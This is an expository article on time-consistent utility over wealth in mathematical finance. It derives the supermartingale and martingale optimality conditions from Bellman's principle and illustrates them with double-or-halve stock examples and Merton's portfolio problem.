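# Time-consistent preferences over wealth: Bellman's principle and the supermartingale and martingale conditions

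## Wealth, information and plans that can be revised

An investor sets a plan on Monday for the wealth she will hold until Wednesday, and she can revise it on Tuesday. Her preferences are time-consistent if the plan she judged best on Monday is still the one she judges best on Tuesday, unless she has since learned something she did not foresee. Decision theory and mathematical finance both study this property. In finance, the usual approach is to give the investor one utility function of wealth for each date and work out how those functions must be related for her preferences to be time-consistent.

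Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considers a person who chooses the best way to use up a fixed stock of consumption and may reconsider later. He concludes that in general the person will not keep to the plan, even if every expectation about future means and desires comes true. *Who Are I*, a survey of the problem by He and Zhou (2021), traces such conflicts to decision criteria that are inconsistent from one date to the next.

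A plan is a rule covering every case the agent foresees, so following one branch of it is not a revision. In an example from Maggis and Maran (2018), *Stochastic Dynamic Utilities and Intertemporal Preferences*, an elder brother can take €1 million or wait two years for his grandmother's villa near Lake Como. An election during those two years brings a 1% chance that Italy leaves the European Union and defaults. The villa would be worth €200,000 after a default and €1.8 million otherwise. His best course is to wait for the election, then take the money if there is a default and the villa if there is not. If he adopts that rule at the start, he carries out his plan by taking the money after a default, and would be revising it only if he took the money without one.

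### Information and expected values

Information at date t is everything the agent knows by then, and it only accumulates. A choice at date t may depend only on that information. If a coin is tossed twice, a bet on the second toss may depend on the first result but not the second.

The conditional expectation of an uncertain quantity X at date t, written Eₜ[X], is its probability-weighted average over the cases still possible given the information at that date. Before two tosses of a fair coin, the expected number of heads is 1. After the first toss, the conditional expectation is 1.5 if the coin landed heads and 0.5 if it landed tails.

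Those two figures average to 1, the value before any toss. This is an instance of the law of iterated expectations, by which today's expectation of tomorrow's expectation equals today's expectation, or Eₛ[Eₜ[X]] = Eₛ[X] whenever date s comes before date t. Tomorrow's estimate will usually differ from today's, but the agent cannot expect today that it will be higher.

A martingale is a process M whose expected next value, given present information, equals its present value: Eₜ[Mₜ₊₁] = Mₜ. If a gambler wins $1 when a fair coin lands heads and loses $1 when it lands tails, the running winnings form a martingale. A supermartingale is a process whose expected next value is at most its present value: Eₜ[Mₜ₊₁] ≤ Mₜ. If the coin lands heads only 40% of the time, the gambler loses 20 cents per toss on average, and the winnings form a supermartingale. They can still rise on any toss, since the inequality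 restricts only the average. By the law of iterated expectations, the inequality also holds over any number of steps. Over ten tosses, the gambler loses $2 on average.

Whether a process is a supermartingale or a martingale depends on the information available and the probabilities used. For example, the winnings from betting on a fair coin are no longer a martingale for someone who has already seen the next toss.

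### A stock that doubles or halves

The numerical examples use a market with two assets, cash and a stock. Cash earns no interest. In each period the stock price either doubles or halves, with equal probability and independently of earlier periods. If an investor puts a fraction f of her wealth in the stock and keeps the rest in cash, a rise multiplies her wealth by 1 + f and a fall multiplies it by 1 − f/2. With half her wealth in the stock, $100 becomes $150 or $75.

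The double-or-halve market is a simple case of the one in *Predictable Forward Performance Processes* (Angoshtari, Zariphopoulou and Zhou, 2019), where the sizes and probabilities of the two moves may change from period to period as long as the investor knows them when the period begins. The paper's conditions for an admissible wealth process also apply here. Nobody adds or withdraws money after the start, each holding depends only on information available when the investor chooses it, and wealth never goes negative. The last condition limits f to the range from −1 to 2. At f = 2 the investor has borrowed as much as she owns to buy stock, and a fall wipes her out. At f = −1 she has sold borrowed stock worth her whole wealth, and a rise wipes her out.

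Keeping a constant fraction in the stock means trading every period, and these trades are part of the plan. An investor with $50 in cash and $50 in stock has $50 in cash and $100 in stock after a rise, and must sell $25 of stock to get back to half. After a fall she has $50 in cash and $25 in stock, and must buy $12.50 of stock. The lecture notes *Optimal investment strategy*, which use the same stock and the same half-and-half rule, give a long-run growth rate of about 6% per period (a factor of 1.0607), although the stock alone has no long-run growth.

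### Utility, risk aversion and certainty equivalents

A utility function assigns a number to each level of wealth, and the agent prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Angoshtari and colleagues require the function to be smooth and increasing, with a slope that decreases as wealth rises. The slope must grow without limit as wealth approaches zero and shrink towards zero as wealth becomes large. The natural logarithm ln x and the square root √x both meet these conditions.

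Utility rises more slowly as wealth grows, so the agent is risk-averse and prefers a sure sum to any gamble with the same average. Her certainty equivalent for a gamble is the sure sum she likes as much as the gamble. For the half-and-half portfolio under logarithmic utility, it is the number c with ln c = ½ ln 150 + ½ ln 75, which gives $106.07, below the average of $112.50. The table shows the same calculation for other holdings, starting from $100 over one period.

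| Fraction in stock | After a rise | After a fall | Average | Certainty equivalent, ln x | Certainty equivalent, √x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ½ | 150 | 75 | 112.50 | 106.07 | 109.28 |
| 1 | 200 | 50 | 125 | 100 | 112.50 |
| 1½ | 250 | 25 | 137.50 | 79.06 | 108.28 |
| 2 | 300 | 0 | 150 | 0 | 75 |

The average rises with each row of the table, but neither investor wants the last row. The logarithmic investor does best with half in the stock, because her certainty equivalent, 100√((1 + f)(1 − f/2)), is largest at f = ½. She is indifferent between holding only stock and holding only cash. The square-root investor is less averse to risk and does best with everything in the stock.

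### A change of plan without any news

An inconsistency can arise with these figures. Suppose that on Monday the investor judges her Wednesday wealth by its logarithm. Logarithms turn the growth over two days into a sum, so her best plan is to hold half her wealth in stock on both days, whatever happens in between, and its certainty equivalent is $112.50. The stock rises, and on Tuesday she has $150. If she now judges Wednesday's wealth by its square root, keeping to the plan has a certainty equivalent of $163.92 and moving everything into stock has one of $168.75, so she abandons the plan.

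Monday's plan already allowed for everything she has learned by Tuesday, and she would have made the same switch with $75. The switch makes her worse off by her Monday preferences, because holding half her wealth in stock on the first day and all of it on the second has a certainty equivalent of $106.07 on Monday, against $112.50 for the original plan.

The conflict arises because the agent judges the same Wednesday by two standards. Other changes in preferences need not cause a conflict, and Halevy's *Time Consistency* (2015) distinguishes three properties that show why. Consider a choice between $100 in week 4 and $105 in week 5. An agent is time-consistent if she ranks the two payments the same way in week 0 and in week 4. Her preferences at a given moment are stationary if adding the same delay to both payments never changes her ranking. They are time-invariant if they depend only on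 the delay from the moment of asking, not on the calendar date. Any two of these properties imply the third, so an agent whose tastes vary with the calendar can be time-consistent without being stationary.

Halevy tested the distinction between stationarity and time consistency on students at the University of British Columbia, who chose between a payment and another amount one week later. The earlier payment was due either at once or in four weeks, and after four weeks the students faced the same kind of choice again. Of the 117 students in the main analysis, more than half were time-consistent, but only about three-quarters of those made stationary choices. About half of the inconsistent students had stationary preferences. Inconsistency therefore has to be tested by asking people again later, because reversing a ranking in a single sitting when both payments move further off does not establish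 it.

### Why utility may differ from date to date

A utility sequence gives the agent a utility function Uₜ for wealth held at each date t, and Uₜ may depend on what has happened up to then. The utility function may be allowed to vary for several reasons, one of which applies even to an agent whose tastes never change.

Suppose the investor cares only about the logarithm of her wealth on Wednesday. She can invest Monday's wealth for two trading periods and Tuesday's for one. Her value function, the best expected utility she can attain from a given date and wealth x onwards, is ln x + 0.118 on Monday, ln x + 0.059 on Tuesday and ln x on Wednesday. For her, $100 on Monday is as good as $112.50 on Wednesday. The same sum is worth less to her as Wednesday approaches because she has fewer chances left to invest it.

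Tastes and circumstances also change. Maggis and Maran mention a fund manager who begins to seek risk under the stress of heavy losses. The elder brother in their example counts each euro at face value while Italy is solvent, but after a default each euro he gains counts for half as much and each euro he loses counts double. His future utility function is therefore uncertain today, and he will learn it only when the date arrives.

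An investor may also not know her distant preferences. The standard method requires her to choose a final date and a utility function for that date at the outset. Angoshtari and colleagues object that few investment problems end on a date anyone knows in advance, and that it is hard to say now how one will judge wealth many years later. They argue that an investor more plausibly knows her preferences for the present or the near future. Senior managers or clients often set the criterion a portfolio manager uses, and they update it much less often than the manager trades.

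People discount delay. Strotz distinguishes two reasons, using the example of a glass of champagne on 26 September. If the date matters because it is his birthday, the weight he gives to that pleasure stays the same as the day approaches, but if it matters because of how far away it is, the weight changes. Whether discounting by distance leads an agent to revise a plan depends on the form of the discount function, which is the weight the agent gives to utility at each future date.

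When utility differs from date to date, the certainty equivalent must use the utility function of each date. *Dual Representation of Quasiconvex Conditional Maps* (2010) gives the formula. The conditional certainty equivalent at date s of a payoff X at a later date t is the amount c for which Uₛ(c) = Eₛ[Uₜ(X)]. For the investor who cares about the logarithm of her wealth on Wednesday, the half-and-half portfolio's Tuesday payoff of $150 or $75 has a conditional certainty equivalent on Monday of exactly $100, her starting wealth. For the all-stock portfolio, it is $94.28. Maggis and Maran describe the same pattern in general for an agent who maximises utility at a final date. She regards her present wealth as equivalent to the outcome of the best strategy and at least as good as the outcome of any other.

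Conditional certainty equivalents are also time-consistent, a property that *Optimal investment and reinsurance under exponential forward preferences* (2022) lists as their first important feature. If two Wednesday payoffs have the same certainty equivalent on Tuesday in every case, they have the same one on Monday. This follows from the law of iterated expectations, because Monday's expected utility is the average of Tuesday's expected utilities.

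### What rescaling leaves unchanged

Multiplying a date's utility function by a positive number, or adding a constant that the agent knows at that date, does not change how she ranks payoffs then. Multiplying by 3 triples the expected utility of every option, and adding a constant changes every option's expected utility by the same amount. The constant may depend on how the stock has moved so far, because she cannot alter it by choosing differently. The logarithmic investor's value functions differ from day to day only by such a constant, which is why she wants half her wealth in the stock every day.

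Other changes to the utility function do alter the ranking. The functions x and ln x rank all sure sums in the same order, but an agent with utility x prefers the all-stock portfolio to $100 in cash, while an agent with utility ln x is indifferent between them. Similarly, Strotz notes that for consumption over time, the utility of a moment's consumption is fixed only up to a linear transformation.

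A multiplier that depends on future events can also change choices. Suppose the logarithmic investor's utility doubles in scale whenever the stock rises. A rise then counts twice as much as a fall, as if its probability were two-thirds, and her best holding goes from half her wealth to all of it. Maggis and Maran prove more generally that choices determine an agent's probabilities and utilities only jointly, because a random rescaling of the utilities can offset any change in the probabilities that leaves the same events impossible.

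Even adding a constant to one date's utility matters when an investor compares sums at different dates. If she drops the 0.059 that separates Monday's utility from Tuesday's and uses plain ln x on both days, her ranking of Tuesday's payoffs doesn't change, but the half-and-half portfolio's conditional certainty equivalent on Monday rises from $100 to $106.07. Utilities at neighbouring dates therefore need a common scale to be comparable.

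## Deriving the two conditions from Bellman's principle

Utilities at neighbouring dates share a scale when the utility of a sum today equals the best expected utility the investor can get from it one date later. Number the dates 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let Uₙ(x) be the utility of wealth x at date n. Bellman's principle for the sequence is then

Uₙ(x) = max Eₙ[Uₙ₊₁(Xₙ₊₁)],

where the maximum runs over every wealth Xₙ₊₁ that an admissible strategy can produce at date n + 1 from wealth x at date n. The logarithmic investor's value functions fit this pattern, because Monday's ln x + 0.118 is the best expected value of Tuesday's ln X + 0.059.

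Richard Bellman devised the principle for problems in which one decision follows another. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, states it as follows: whatever the first decisions were, the remaining ones must be optimal for the state those decisions led to. He wanted to avoid searching through whole plans. In the double-or-halve market, a ten-period plan has to specify a holding for every run of rises and falls that may precede each trade, so such a search would have to choose 1,023 holdings together. Bellman observed that the decision maker needs only a rule for what to do now, given the current state. He turned the principle into an equation of the same form as the one above, in which the best expected return with N stages to go is the largest attainable expectation of the best return with N − 1 stages to go.

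Bellman's verbal principle and Bellman's equation are different statements. Groenewegen (1981), in *Characterization of Optimal Strategies in Dynamic Games*, blames the confusion between them on Bellman's rather loose derivation of one from the other. He also gives a condition under which the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal. The condition is that, at each date, total utility is the sum of a part fixed by the past and a positive multiple of a part that depends only on what happens from then on, and that the choices still available depend only on the current state. Utility of final wealth meets this condition when wealth is the state, and so does a discounted sum of utilities.

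### From the principle to the two conditions

Take any admissible wealth process X, however badly chosen. At date n the investor knows her wealth Xₙ, and the holding she picks leads to some Xₙ₊₁ at the next date. That Xₙ₊₁ is one of the candidates in Bellman's maximum, so its expected utility cannot exceed the maximum:

Eₙ[Uₙ₊₁(Xₙ₊₁)] ≤ Uₙ(Xₙ).

This is the supermartingale condition. The argument relies only on X being admissible, so the inequality holds for every admissible process, at every date and in every case. It also holds over several periods, so Eₙ[Uₘ(Xₘ)] ≤ Uₙ(Xₙ) for any later date m.

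The gap between the two sides measures how much the investor's choice at date n costs her. Call it the loss, Lₙ = Uₙ(Xₙ) − Eₙ[Uₙ₊₁(Xₙ₊₁)], which is never negative. If she adds up the losses from date 0 to date m − 1 and takes expectations, the intermediate utilities cancel and leave

U₀(x) − E[Uₘ(Xₘ)] = E[L₀ + L₁ + … + Lₘ₋₁].

Utility along X is a martingale exactly when every loss is zero, meaning that her holding attains the maximum at each date in every case with positive probability. Since no loss can be negative, a good decision later cannot make up for a bad one earlier.

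In the lecture slides *Dynamic Programming Approach*, Dybvig (2021) explains the same quantity for an investor with a value function. Her value at date n is the utility she can expect if she has followed some candidate strategy until then and now switches to the optimal one. If the candidate is itself optimal, the switch changes nothing, and the value moves only with luck, which averages to zero. Under any other candidate, the value also falls as she spends longer on the wrong strategy. Dybvig interprets the expected fall between two dates as the utility lost to irreversible mistakes made between them.

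The martingale condition also needs a strategy that attains the maximum, and sometimes none exists. Suppose an investor in the double-or-halve market values each dollar equally and must keep her wealth above zero. Her average wealth grows by a factor of 1 + f/4 per period, so she always prefers a larger f, but she cannot choose f = 2 because a fall would then wipe her out. If we take the best value as the limit when f approaches 2, her utility sequence is x/1.5ⁿ. Utility along every admissible process is then a supermartingale but not a martingale.

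If there are infinitely many possible cases, nearly optimal choices in each of them may not combine into a single strategy whose expected utility is well defined. Groenewegen's proof of the supermartingale property assumes that they do. The difficulty does not arise in the double-or-halve market, where only finitely many price histories lead to any date.

### From the two conditions back to an optimal plan

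Now suppose the investor knows only that their utility sequence meets the two conditions, which Angoshtari and colleagues state as follows. For any starting wealth, utility is a supermartingale along every admissible process X and a martingale along some admissible process X*.

Choose a date n and a later date m, and let Y be any admissible process that coincides with X* up to date n and may differ from it afterwards. The two processes have the same wealth at date n, so

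Eₙ[Uₘ(Yₘ)] ≤ Uₙ(X*ₙ) = Eₙ[Uₘ(X*ₘ)].

The inequality is the supermartingale condition for Y, and the equality is the martingale condition for X*. No alternative therefore beats X*.

For n = 0, this proves that X* is the best plan at the outset. For later n, it proves that an investor who has followed X* so far cannot do better by leaving it, given what she has learned. The same holds for every future date m, provided she judges wealth at that date by that date's utility.

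Not every pair of utility functions can satisfy both conditions. Suppose an investor's utility is ln x on Tuesday and √x on Wednesday. On Monday, her best plan for Tuesday is to hold half her wealth in stock, and her best plan for Wednesday is to hold all her wealth in stock on both days. No wealth process is best for both dates, so none can satisfy the martingale condition while the supermartingale condition holds, even if she rescales the two functions.

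Korn, in *The Martingale Optimality Principle*, proves the result for a single final date and notes how short the argument is compared with the usual proofs of optimality. But the theorem assumes that a strategy with both properties exists, which Korn calls "quite a strong assumption". In practice, the hard part is finding the utility sequence and the strategy. The investor can then check them one period at a time.

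The proof covers only the wealth levels that X* reaches. If an investor departs from the plan and reaches another wealth level, the proof needs a process that starts there and satisfies the martingale condition from then on. Korn's theorem gives the optimum from every date and wealth because its conditions apply to every starting point. The horizon m must also be finite. Over an infinite horizon, a process can satisfy the conditions without being optimal. For example, a gambler who always waits for a better offer preserves the value of the game but never collects anything.

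### Logarithmic utility in numbers

In the double-or-halve market, the sequence Uₙ(x) = ln x − 0.0589n meets both conditions. If an investor has wealth x at date n and puts a fraction f in the stock, her expected utility at the next date is

ln x + ½ ln[(1 + f)(1 − f/2)] − 0.0589(n + 1).

Wealth enters only through ln x, so the best fraction does not depend on wealth. The product in square brackets is largest at f = ½, where it is 1.125. Half the logarithm of 1.125 is 0.0589, which cancels one period's deduction and leaves ln x − 0.0589n, which is Uₙ(x). Bellman's principle therefore holds at every date and every wealth. The table gives the change in utility over one period for several holdings.

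| Fraction in stock | Change after a rise | Change after a fall | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.0589 | −0.0589 | −0.0589 |
| ¼ | +0.1643 | −0.1924 | −0.0141 |
| ½ | +0.3466 | −0.3466 | 0 |
| ¾ | +0.5007 | −0.5289 | −0.0141 |
| 1 | +0.6343 | −0.7520 | −0.0589 |
| 1½ | +0.8574 | −1.4452 | −0.2939 |

At f = ½, utility along the optimal process rises or falls by 0.3466 with equal probability, so its expected change is zero. Every other row has a negative expected change. Holding only cash and holding only stock both lower expected utility by 0.0589 per period, since cash gives up all the growth and stock carries enough risk to cancel it.

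With logarithmic utility, the investor can convert these losses into money. An expected loss of 0.0589 is equivalent to losing 5.7% of her wealth, so if she has $100, holding cash for one period and then following the best plan is worth as much to her as following the best plan from the start with $94.28. At f = ¼ the loss is about 1.4% per period, which compounds to about 13% over ten periods.

When a strategy changes its holding with the date or with past prices, its loss in each period is still the loss for the fraction it holds then. For example, if an investor holds only stock for two periods and half in stock from then on, expected utility falls by 0.0589 in each of the first two periods and then stays level.

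The condition concerns averages, so a suboptimal plan can still do better in a single run of prices. An investor who holds only stock has about a 38% chance of ending up richer after ten periods than one who holds half her wealth in stock, because this happens whenever the price rises in at least six of the ten periods. In those cases her utility has grown more than under the optimal plan, although at every step she expected it to grow less.

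The supermartingale condition depends on which strategies are admissible as well as on the utility function. Someone who knows each move of the stock in advance can hold f = 2 before a rise, which triples his wealth, and f = −1 before a fall, which multiplies it by 1.5. His utility then rises by 0.693 per period on average. This doesn't contradict the condition, because his strategy is not admissible for the investor.

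### Utility received along the way

An investor who consumes part of her wealth receives utility before the final date. Spending reduces her wealth and the utility of what is left, even if she spends optimally. Dybvig therefore tracks the sum of the utility from consumption so far and the discounted value of the remaining wealth. This sum is a supermartingale under any strategy and a martingale under an optimal one.

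The lecture notes *Thirfty and equalizing policies* (2023) contain a proof for problems with a discounted reward in each period. If rewards are never negative, the discounted value of the remaining problem is by itself a supermartingale under every policy. Under an optimal policy, it falls each period by the reward the agent expects to collect.

Suppose a person has $100 to spend over two dates, with no risk, no discounting, and logarithmic utility at each date. Her best plan is to spend $50 each time, which gives a total utility of 2 ln 50 = 7.824. After she spends the first $50, she has received 3.912 and can get another 3.912 from the rest, so the total is still 7.824. If she instead spends $80 first, she receives 4.382 and can get only 2.996 from the remaining $20. The total falls to 7.378, and she cannot recover the difference.

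### Consistent choices that fail the conditions

The two conditions are sufficient for consistent choice but not necessary. An investor who uses ln x at every date still holds half her wealth in the stock throughout and never wants to revise the plan. But her utility rises by 0.0589 per period on average under this plan, so the supermartingale condition fails. Subtracting 0.0589n from ln x restores the condition without changing her choices.

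For other utility functions, the correction may need a multiplier. The investor who uses √x at every date does best by holding all her wealth in stock, which gives her an expected utility of 1.0607√x one date later. Her consistent choices meet the two conditions if she writes her utility at date n as 0.943ⁿ√x. In each case she computes the best expected utility one date ahead, compares it with her utility now, and adjusts the scale of the next date's function to make the two equal.

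Rescaling works here because the best expected utility one date ahead has the same shape as today's utility. An investor can be consistent without this property if the market offers little choice. Suppose the stock still doubles or halves but rises only one time in three, so that its average return is zero. A risk-averse investor then holds only cash. Even if she used ln x for one date and √x for the next, her plan would be the same for every horizon and she would never change it. Multiplying ln x by a constant and adding another cannot produce √x, so no rescaling makes the conditions hold.

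Her preferences for the two dates conflict when she is offered the following choice. On Monday she can choose either $108 for certain on Tuesday or a coin toss that pays $150 or $75 on Tuesday. If she uses Tuesday's utility, ln x, she prefers the sure sum, because the toss has a certainty equivalent of $106.07. If she uses Wednesday's utility, √x, and holds the money in cash until then, the toss has a certainty equivalent of $109.28 and she prefers it.

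For today's and later choices to agree on every possible gamble, the best expected utility one date ahead must rank all gambles as today's utility does. Two utility functions that rank every gamble alike differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant. Once the investor rescales utility to remove the multiplier and the constant, the two conditions are therefore necessary, but only if she demands consistency over a rich enough set of choices.

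Cohen and Elliott (2018), in *Time consistency and moving horizons in risk measures*, give an equivalence that needs no common scale. In their setting, an agent at each date assigns a value to every available policy and picks the best of those that agree with what she has already done. Her choices are time-consistent if, at every date, the policy she ends up following is worth as much to her as the one she planned. They prove that two statements are equivalent:

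- Every optimal choice is time-consistent, whatever the set of available policies (subject to a technical condition, compactness).
- If two policies agree before date t, and at date t one is worth at least as much as the other in every case, then it is worth at least as much at every earlier date too.

In one half of the proof, the agent can choose only among two policies, X and X′, that agree until date t, and the mixtures that follow X in some cases and X′ in the others. If X is at least as good as X′ at date t in every case, she may end up following X. Consistency then requires her to value X at an earlier date as highly as her best choice, and so at least as highly as X′.

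The other half works back from the last date. Suppose that at every date after s, the policy the agent ends up following is worth as much as the plan she makes at that date. At date s + 1 she could still keep to her date-s plan, so at that date the plan is worth no more than the policy she follows. By the monotonicity in the theorem's second statement, the plan is worth no more than the policy at date s either. Since the plan was the best available at date s, the two are worth the same at that date.

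Monotonicity concerns only how policies are ranked, so a policy's value at one date need not equal its expected value at the next. As a corollary, Cohen and Elliott show that values given by Bellman's equation satisfy monotonicity. The expected utility of wealth at a fixed final date also satisfies it, by the law of iterated expectations. An investor who always judges policies by their expected utility of wealth at the same final date is therefore time-consistent in any market and under any restriction on her trades.

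A horizon that moves forward with the calendar breaks this pattern, as the double-or-halve market shows. Suppose the investor always judges wealth two days ahead by its logarithm, and that from Tuesday her fund allows only two courses: holding half her wealth in stock until Wednesday and then only cash until Thursday, or holding a quarter in stock until Thursday. On Monday she looks ahead to Wednesday and prefers the first course, which adds 0.0589 to expected log wealth by then, against 0.0448 for the second. On Tuesday she looks ahead to Thursday and prefers the second, which adds 0.0896 by then, against 0.0589 for the first. Without the restriction she would hold half in stock every day and the conflict would not arise. Subtracting 0.0589n from her utility does not help, because the restriction rules out the only process that met the martingale condition.

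Whether the two conditions hold therefore depends on both the utility sequence and the market. Cohen and Elliott make the same point about forward utilities, which remove the problem of the moving horizon but depend on the model of the market. They propose a weaker property for investors who cannot meet the full requirement. A choice is dependable if any later revision would have looked at least as good as the original choice to the earlier self, had she been able to consider it. The fund investor fails this test too, because her Monday self prefers the plan she later abandons.

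A restriction on trading can also produce consistency by removing the opportunity to revise earlier decisions. The investor who judged Wednesday's wealth by its logarithm on Monday and by its square root on Tuesday is time-consistent in Cohen and Elliott's sense if she can trade only on Monday. They acknowledge this as a drawback of their definition, which does not require today's decisions to make the agent happy later.

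### The history of the martingale optimality principle

The first version of the two conditions came from the study of gambling. In *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965), Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage considered a player who chooses among the gambles available at each level of wealth to maximize expected utility when play ends. They showed that the highest expected utility the player can attain, as a function of wealth, is the smallest function that is never below the utility of stopping and whose expected value does not rise under any available gamble. This function of the player's wealth is therefore a supermartingale under every strategy.

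Dubins and Savage also characterised optimal strategies by two properties they named thrifty and equalizing. A thrifty strategy makes no immediate mistake that later play cannot repair, and *Thirfty and equalizing policies* proves that this is equivalent to the martingale condition. An equalizing strategy eventually collects nearly all the value still available. This second property matters only when play can go on for ever, since nothing remains to collect at a fixed final date. In *On the Dubins and Savage Characterization of Optimal Strategies*, Sudderth (1972) carried the result over to standard probability theory, extended it to more payoff functions and added conditions for strategies that are only nearly optimal.

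Control theorists developed the idea separately for systems that evolve continuously. *In memoriam* (Obłój and Zariphopoulou, 2021) credits Mark Davis's 1971 doctoral thesis, supervised by Pravin Varaiya, with starting the martingale theory of stochastic control. In 1973 Davis and Varaiya published dynamic programming conditions for systems whose state the controller only partly observes. For these systems, the expectations in the two conditions must use only what the controller knows, not the full state.

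*On optimal policies and martingales in dynamic programming* (Rieder, 1976) brought martingales to dynamic programming with general states and actions, and gave several necessary and sufficient conditions for a policy to be optimal. Groenewegen had proved a similar characterisation from Bellman's principle in 1975, and found a shorter martingale proof with Kees van Hee in 1977. Groenewegen's 1981 monograph extends the characterisation to utilities that depend on the whole history and to games with several players, where each player's strategy must be optimal given what the others do.

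Karatzas and Sudderth (2010), in *Two Characterizations of Optimality in Dynamic Programming*, state that "in great generality" a plan is optimal if and only if it is thrifty and equalizing. They compare this with a test common in economics, which combines an equation linking marginal utilities at consecutive dates with a condition on the distant future. *Martingale Approach to Stochastic Control with Discretionary Stopping* gives continuous-time versions of both properties for an agent who also chooses when to stop, and a proof that a thrifty strategy exists.

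In all this work, the payoff is given first and the value function is derived from it. Marek Musiela and Thaleia Zariphopoulou reversed the order in 2006. They started from the investor's utility today and used the supermartingale and martingale conditions to define which later utilities may follow it. This was the origin of forward utilities.

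## Working backwards from a final date to find the optimal wealth

The investor fixes a final date and a utility function for wealth on that date, and Bellman's equation gives her utility functions for all earlier dates. She starts with the last trade. For each level of wealth she might have then, she finds the holding with the highest expected final utility and records that utility as the value of that wealth. She then repeats the calculation one date earlier, using the recorded values in place of the final utility, and continues back to the present.

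Take the double-or-halve market with two periods and final utility 2√x, and write V₂(x) = 2√x. If the investor has wealth x one period before the end and puts a fraction f in the stock, her expected final utility is

2√x × ½[√(1 + f) + √(1 − f/2)].

Wealth appears only in the factor 2√x, so the best fraction, f = 1, is the same at every wealth. At that holding, one more dollar in stock would gain her $1 after a rise and lose her 50 cents after a fall. But after a fall she has a quarter of the wealth she would have after a rise, so each dollar is worth twice as much to her, and the gain and the loss cancel.

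At f = 1 the second factor is 1.0607, so V₁(x) = 2.1213√x. Going back one more step multiplies the value by 1.0607 again, so V₀(x) = 2.25√x. The value of $100 at the start is therefore 22.5. The table shows whether the two conditions hold at every point where the investor trades.

| Date and wealth | Value | Expected next value, all in stock | Expected next value, half in stock | Expected next value, all in cash |
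|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, $100 | 22.50 | 22.50 | 22.18 | 21.21 |
| After a rise, $200 | 30.00 | 30.00 | 29.57 | 28.28 |
| After a fall, $50 | 15.00 | 15.00 | 14.78 | 14.14 |

After a rise, for example, the all-stock investor ends with $400 or $100, which have utilities of 40 and 20, an average of 30. In each row, holding all her wealth in stock keeps the expected value constant, and the other holdings lower it. If she holds cash for the first period and then follows the best plan, her expected utility is 21.21, the same as if she had started with $88.89 and followed the best plan throughout.

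The recursion also gives the best continuation from wealth levels that the best plan never reaches. For example, an investor who held cash in the first period has $100 at the second date. The value V₁ of that wealth is 21.21, and the best choice is to hold all stock. In the MIT lecture handout *Dynamic Programming*, Kogan (2010) proves that when returns are independent and have the same distribution in every period, the value and the best holding depend on the past only through current wealth.

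With other utility functions, the best fraction of wealth to hold in stock may vary with wealth. Suppose the investor must end with at least $20 and has final utility 2√(x − 20). She sets $20 aside in cash and invests the rest as before, so V₀(x) = 2.25√(x − 20). With $100 she holds 80% in stock. After a rise she has $180 and holds 89% in stock, and after a fall she has $60 and holds 67%.

### The drift argument in continuous time

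In continuous-time models the investor can trade at every moment. The standard model replaces the coin toss with a Brownian motion W, a random path whose changes over separate intervals are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variance equal to the length of the interval. The stock price S follows dS/S = μ dt + σ dW, where μ is the mean annual return and σ is the volatility. If cash earns no interest and the investor keeps a fraction f of her wealth X in stock, her wealth follows dX = fX(μ dt + σ dW).

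Let V(t, x) be the value of wealth x at time t. If V is smooth, Itô's formula gives its change along her wealth process:

dV = [Vₜ + fμxVₓ + ½f²σ²x²Vₓₓ] dt + fσxVₓ dW.

Here Vₜ is the slope of V in time, Vₓ is its slope in wealth, and Vₓₓ is the rate at which Vₓ changes with wealth. The Vₓₓ term has no counterpart in ordinary calculus and appears because the square of a short random move is about as large as the mean return over the same period. With a volatility of 20% a year, a stock typically moves 1.26% in a trading day, and the square of that is 0.016%. A mean return of 6% a year amounts to 0.024% a day.

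The expression in square brackets is the drift, the expected change in value per unit of time. The dW term averages to zero, provided that it is a true martingale and not merely a local one. If the drift were positive for some f, the investor could hold that fraction for a short while and raise her expected value, which the supermartingale condition rules out. If it were negative for every f, no strategy could satisfy the martingale condition. The largest drift must therefore be exactly zero at every time and wealth:

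Vₜ + max [fμxVₓ + ½f²σ²x²Vₓₓ] = 0,

where the maximum runs over f and V equals the final utility at the final date T. This is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, and the investor solves it backwards from T.

Merton (1969), in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection under Uncertainty*, derived the equation differently. He divided time into periods of length h, applied Bellman's principle to one period, and expanded the value function around current wealth. The expected change in wealth and the expected squared change are both proportional to h, so both remain after dividing by h and letting h go to zero.

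If V is concave in wealth, the fraction that maximises the drift is f = μ/(σ²R), where R = −xVₓₓ/Vₓ is the relative risk aversion of the value function. R measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as wealth grows. The investor therefore holds more stock when its mean return is higher, and less when its volatility or her risk aversion is higher.

### Merton's problem in numbers

Merton's problem is to find the best investment and consumption for an investor whose relative risk aversion R is the same at every wealth. Her utility is U(x) = x^(1−R)/(1 − R), or ln x when R = 1, so R = ½ gives 2√x. In the first example, the investor has R = 3 and consumes nothing until the final date. The interest rate is zero, and the stock has an excess return (its mean return above cash) of μ = 6% and a volatility of σ = 20%.

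Her final utility is −1/(2x²). It's negative, but it rises with wealth. The lecture notes *Introduction to Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs) for Finance* (2015) try a value function of the form V(t, x) = g(t)U(x), in which time changes only the scale. With these numbers, the drift of V becomes

(1/x²) × [g × (0.06f − 0.06f²) − ½g′],

where g′ is the slope of g. The best fraction is f = ½, whatever her wealth and however much time remains. At f = ½ the part in round brackets is 0.015, so the drift is zero when g′ = 0.03g. Since g must equal 1 at the final date, g(t) = e^(−0.03(T−t)) and

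V(t, x) = −e^(−0.03(T−t))/(2x²).

With $100 and ten years to go, this value equals the utility of a sure $116.18 at the end.

For any other fraction f the drift is negative. Dividing it by xVₓ expresses it as a share of wealth and gives −0.06(f − ½)² per year, which is the change in her certainty-equivalent growth rate from holding the wrong fraction. In general the reduction is ½Rσ² times the squared distance from the best fraction. The table gives the growth rates and the certainty equivalent of keeping each fraction for ten years, starting from $100.

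| Fraction in stock | Mean return per year | Charge for risk | Certainty-equivalent growth | Cost against the best | Certainty equivalent after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.5% | $100.00 |
| ¼ | 1.5% | 0.375% | 1.125% | 0.375% | $111.91 |
| ½ | 3% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0% | $116.18 |
| ¾ | 4.5% | 3.375% | 1.125% | 0.375% | $111.91 |
| 1 | 6% | 6% | 0% | 1.5% | $100.00 |
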